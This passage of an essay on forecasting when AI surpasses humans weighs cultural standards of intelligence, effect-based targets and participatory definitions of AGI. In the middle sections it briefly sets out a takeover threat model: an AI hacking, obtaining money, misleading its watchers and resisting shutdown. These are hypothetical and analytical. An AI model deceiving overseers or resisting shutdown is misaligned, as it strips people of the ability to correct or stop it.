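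Some standards may be impossible for a machine to meet. Chewa villagers could say that *tumikila*, the responsible side of *nzelu*, belongs only to people raised by the village who have duties to relatives there. By that standard, a machine will never surpass the villagers, however well it behaves. "Never" still answers the question of when machines will surpass people, so even this case doesn't support the sceptic's view that the question is meaningless.

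This standard rules out a date on which every community would agree. But it would also exclude most people in London or Lusaka, so it doesn't compare machines with humanity as a whole. A researcher could ask the villagers whether they would credit an outsider with *tumikila* after years of reliable help. If they would, the standard concerns conduct, and a machine might meet it one day. Otherwise, it concerns belonging to the community, and progress in AI won't help a machine meet it.

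### Forecasting effects instead

Forecasters can avoid many of these problems by predicting what machines will do to the world instead of how intelligent they will be. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists several such targets. One is the automation of scientific research, from forming a hypothesis to running the experiment. The Nobel Turing Challenge makes this target more specific by asking for discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Another target is transformative AI, which forecasters often define as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. If the world economy normally grows by about 3% a year, a tenfold acceleration would mean 30% growth, and the economy would double in under three years instead of about 23.

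These targets suit people who must make decisions. In 2024 exercises that simulated an AI crisis, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The RAND review suggests reacting to observable events instead, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or doing more than half of AI research.

Arguments that AI is dangerous may depend only on particular capacities. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* points out that an AI system can be dangerous without being a great composer or art historian. Its author adds in the comments that the risk doesn't seem to change in any special way when a machine becomes smarter than half of humanity. To escape human control, a system would need to do things like break into computers, obtain money, mislead the people watching it and prevent them from switching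 it off. If the invented machine could do all this once it scored 130 on abstract problems, the danger would begin after two years, six years before the machine dominated people. A community that cares mostly about social judgement would still consider the machine less intelligent than people when the danger began.

Russell uses chimpanzees to make the same point. We don't outperform chimpanzees in every ability, but they survive only because we allow it, and learning that "smarter than a chimpanzee" is a meaningless concept wouldn't help them. The comparison shows that one species can control another without beating it on every test, but not that AI will want to control us. For that, Russell relies on a separate argument that a machine with a badly specified goal will resist being switched off because it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards.

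People who think AI could rapidly improve itself don't need a scale of intelligence either. They can argue as follows:

1. People can build systems that are better than people at designing AI.
2. Each system can build a successor that is better at this by at least as large a proportion as the last improvement.
3. Another capacity that matters to us, such as breaking into computers, grows along with this skill.
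4. So, unless something interferes, machines will become far better than people at that too.

The second premise is the most doubtful. If each generation is 10% better than the one before, the 25th successor will be nearly eleven times as good as the original. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no successor will be more than about 21% better than the original. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the leading philosophical defences of rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions without enough support. Whether he is right depends on how research works and what limits it, and a relativist and a universalist could agree about that.

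The effects of machines also depend on more than their abilities. The Technium essay calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". Kelly's example is ageing. Researchers can't speed up cell metabolism, so experiments on living things take months or years however clever the experimenter is. A forecaster who expects machines to surpass every biologist in 2030 should probably expect the cures to come later.

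The RAND review warns that dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology may appear before a system meets any definition of AGI, and may matter before many people use it. It notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have therefore written safety policies that require extra precautions when a model acquires particular dangerous capabilities, whether or not the model counts as generally intelligent.

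### Effects that everyone would recognise

Relativists can object that a forecast about effects still depends on cultural standards. "Economically valuable work", for example, leaves out the unpaid care that families give their own members. If more families paid for care that machines could provide, machines could come closer to doing most economically valuable work without becoming more capable.

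The clearest case is a standard based on money alone. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. This target is easier to check than most, but profit depends on the market as much as on what the systems can do. A company could miss the target by charging too little for an excellent system, or meet it with a mediocre one that had no competitors.

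Similar problems affect two other tests that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss in their 2024 paper. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months, so success depends on what the market rewards. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Societies have different jobs, and a congregation might accept a machine as its accountant but not as its priest.

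But some effects depend much less on local values. A good way to identify them is to ask whether people with different ideas of intelligence would agree that the effect had occurred:

| Predicted effect | What people might still dispute |
|---|---|
| AI earns a company $100 billion in profit | Whether profit shows anything about ability |
| Machines can do most human jobs acceptably | What counts as a job, and who decides what is acceptable |
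| AI does most of the research that improves AI | How to divide the credit between people and machines |
| An AI system keeps running for a week after its operators try to shut it down | Very little, if the operators keep records |
| A cyberattack run by AI cuts off a city's electricity for a day | Whether AI or a person was in charge |

Differing standards of intelligence matter least for predicting loss of control and physical harm, because people can recognise these without deciding what is worth doing or paying for. A Luo grandmother and a software engineer could disagree completely about whether the system that cut off their electricity was intelligent, but both would notice the outage. Automated research is the next least affected. If an AI company dismissed all its human researchers and its models kept improving as fast as before, few people would deny that machines were doing the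 research, whatever they thought it was worth.

Values still affect which effects forecasters choose to predict. A failed attempt to shut down a machine is a fact for everyone, and so is the number of old people who have only a machine to talk to. Researchers may forecast failed shutdowns and ignore the lonely old people because of what they fear most.

### Who should choose the target?

Values also affect how a definition of AGI treats goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that many definitions treat intelligence as skill in achieving whatever goals one has. Under such a definition, a machine that brilliantly pursued a worthless goal would count as intelligent, and one that refused because it saw that the goal was worthless would get no credit for noticing. Someone who thinks an intelligent person can tell which goals are worth pursuing would rank the second machine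 higher.

Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI has already arrived involves a similar choice. He and another AI researcher, Peter Norvig, argued in 2023 that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the models were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that this treats arithmetic and accuracy as less important than translation or writing code, and that the two don't explain why.

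Even a modest attempt to create a shared vocabulary involves value judgments. Google DeepMind researchers proposed levels of AGI, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, so that people could compare systems, assess risks and measure progress. But the best scale for one purpose may not be the best for another. A scale for risk might weight hacking heavily and poetry hardly at all, while a scale for progress might weight them equally.

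Companies and AI researchers now make most of these choices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people AI will affect to take part, particularly those it is most likely to harm. They think experts need to do more than publish their assumptions, citing a study of reports by the UN's climate panel. Developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of the panel's summary for policymakers, and many other readers lacked the specialist knowledge to work out how different assumptions would have changed the results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people studies and debates an issue, rather than a referendum on every definition.

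An assembly could give a target more legitimacy, but it couldn't make that target the correct definition of intelligence. If the full relativist is right, no correct definition exists, and if the universalist is right, a majority can be mistaken. Participation is more useful for deciding what society should watch for, because the people who will live with the results have a strong claim to say which losses they fear and how much evidence should justify action.

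The 2025 paper goes further and asks researchers to stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field and to pursue many goals instead. It does not rule out that better definitions could save AGI as a goal. It rejects that approach mainly because people who adopt AGI as a goal usually want a single vision for the whole field, and because the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully someone defines them.

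Forecasts need measurable targets even when people have many different goals for machines. A hospital might want machines that diagnose rare diseases, and a village might want machines that can safely watch its children, but a forecaster can't give a date for either until someone specifies how many diagnoses must be right or what the machine must do when a child runs towards the river. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept much of this. Their first recommendation is that researchers describe their goals in highly specific language, and they say that anyone who praises "generality" should first define the properties they mean in a way that others can measure.

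This conflicts slightly with the 2024 paper, which notes that less powerful groups sometimes resist measurement because institutions use numbers to justify decisions against them. Villagers might reasonably refuse to let a company turn their idea of a responsible person into a test score. They could still say which mistakes would make them send the machine away, and a forecaster could try to predict when machines would stop making those mistakes.
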